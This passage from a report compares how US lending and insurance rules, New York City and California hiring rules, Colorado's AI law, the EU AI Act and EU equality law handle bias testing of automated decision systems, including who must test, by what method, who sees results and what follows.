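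The two results support the researchers' argument, because the formula can't determine whether dividing people by credit score is fair. They also show a limit of the solution, since a lender could report whichever version looks better. American law also lacks fixed thresholds, so the European test isn't the only one that is hard to automate, but the European test gives companies even less numerical guidance.

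### The rules compared

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Must the company test? | Method | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **US lending:** disparate impact confirmed for home loans, disputed federally for other credit | No express federal duty | Lender's choice, often adverse impact ratios and a search for alternatives | Examiners who ask for it; often the other side in a lawsuit | Lender must justify the gap and can still lose to a less discriminatory alternative |
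| **Colorado insurance:** governance rule in force, testing rule not adopted | Must have an anti-discrimination program; no set tests yet | None adopted; 2023 draft used thresholds of 5 points and 5 percent | State regulator, in confidence | Duty to remedy unfair discrimination; possible fines or loss of license |
| **New York insurance:** guidance in force | Expected before release and at least yearly | Three steps, with measures and thresholds chosen by the insurer | State regulator on request | Change the model, or justify it and search for alternatives every year |
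| **NAIC bulletin:** adopted by 23 states and Washington, D.C. as of early 2026; examination tool in development | Encouraged | Insurer's choice | State examiners | Action under existing insurance law |
| **New York City hiring:** in force, weakly enforced | Yes, through a yearly independent audit | Impact ratios by sex, race and both combined | The public | No automatic consequence; fines only for breaking audit or notice rules |
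| **California hiring:** in force | No, but a lack of testing can count as evidence | Employer's choice | Agency or court in a dispute | Employer's response becomes evidence |
| **Colorado general AI law:** due to start January 1, 2027 | No | None | Consumers get notices, not test results | Existing discrimination law applies |
| **EU AI Act:** high-risk duties start December 2, 2027 | Yes, including checks of data for bias | Provider's choice; bias standard still in draft | Authorities on request | Correct or withdraw the system; possible fines |
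| **EU equality law:** in force | No general duty | Statistics or other evidence | Court or equality body in a dispute | Company must prove that the practice is appropriate and necessary |
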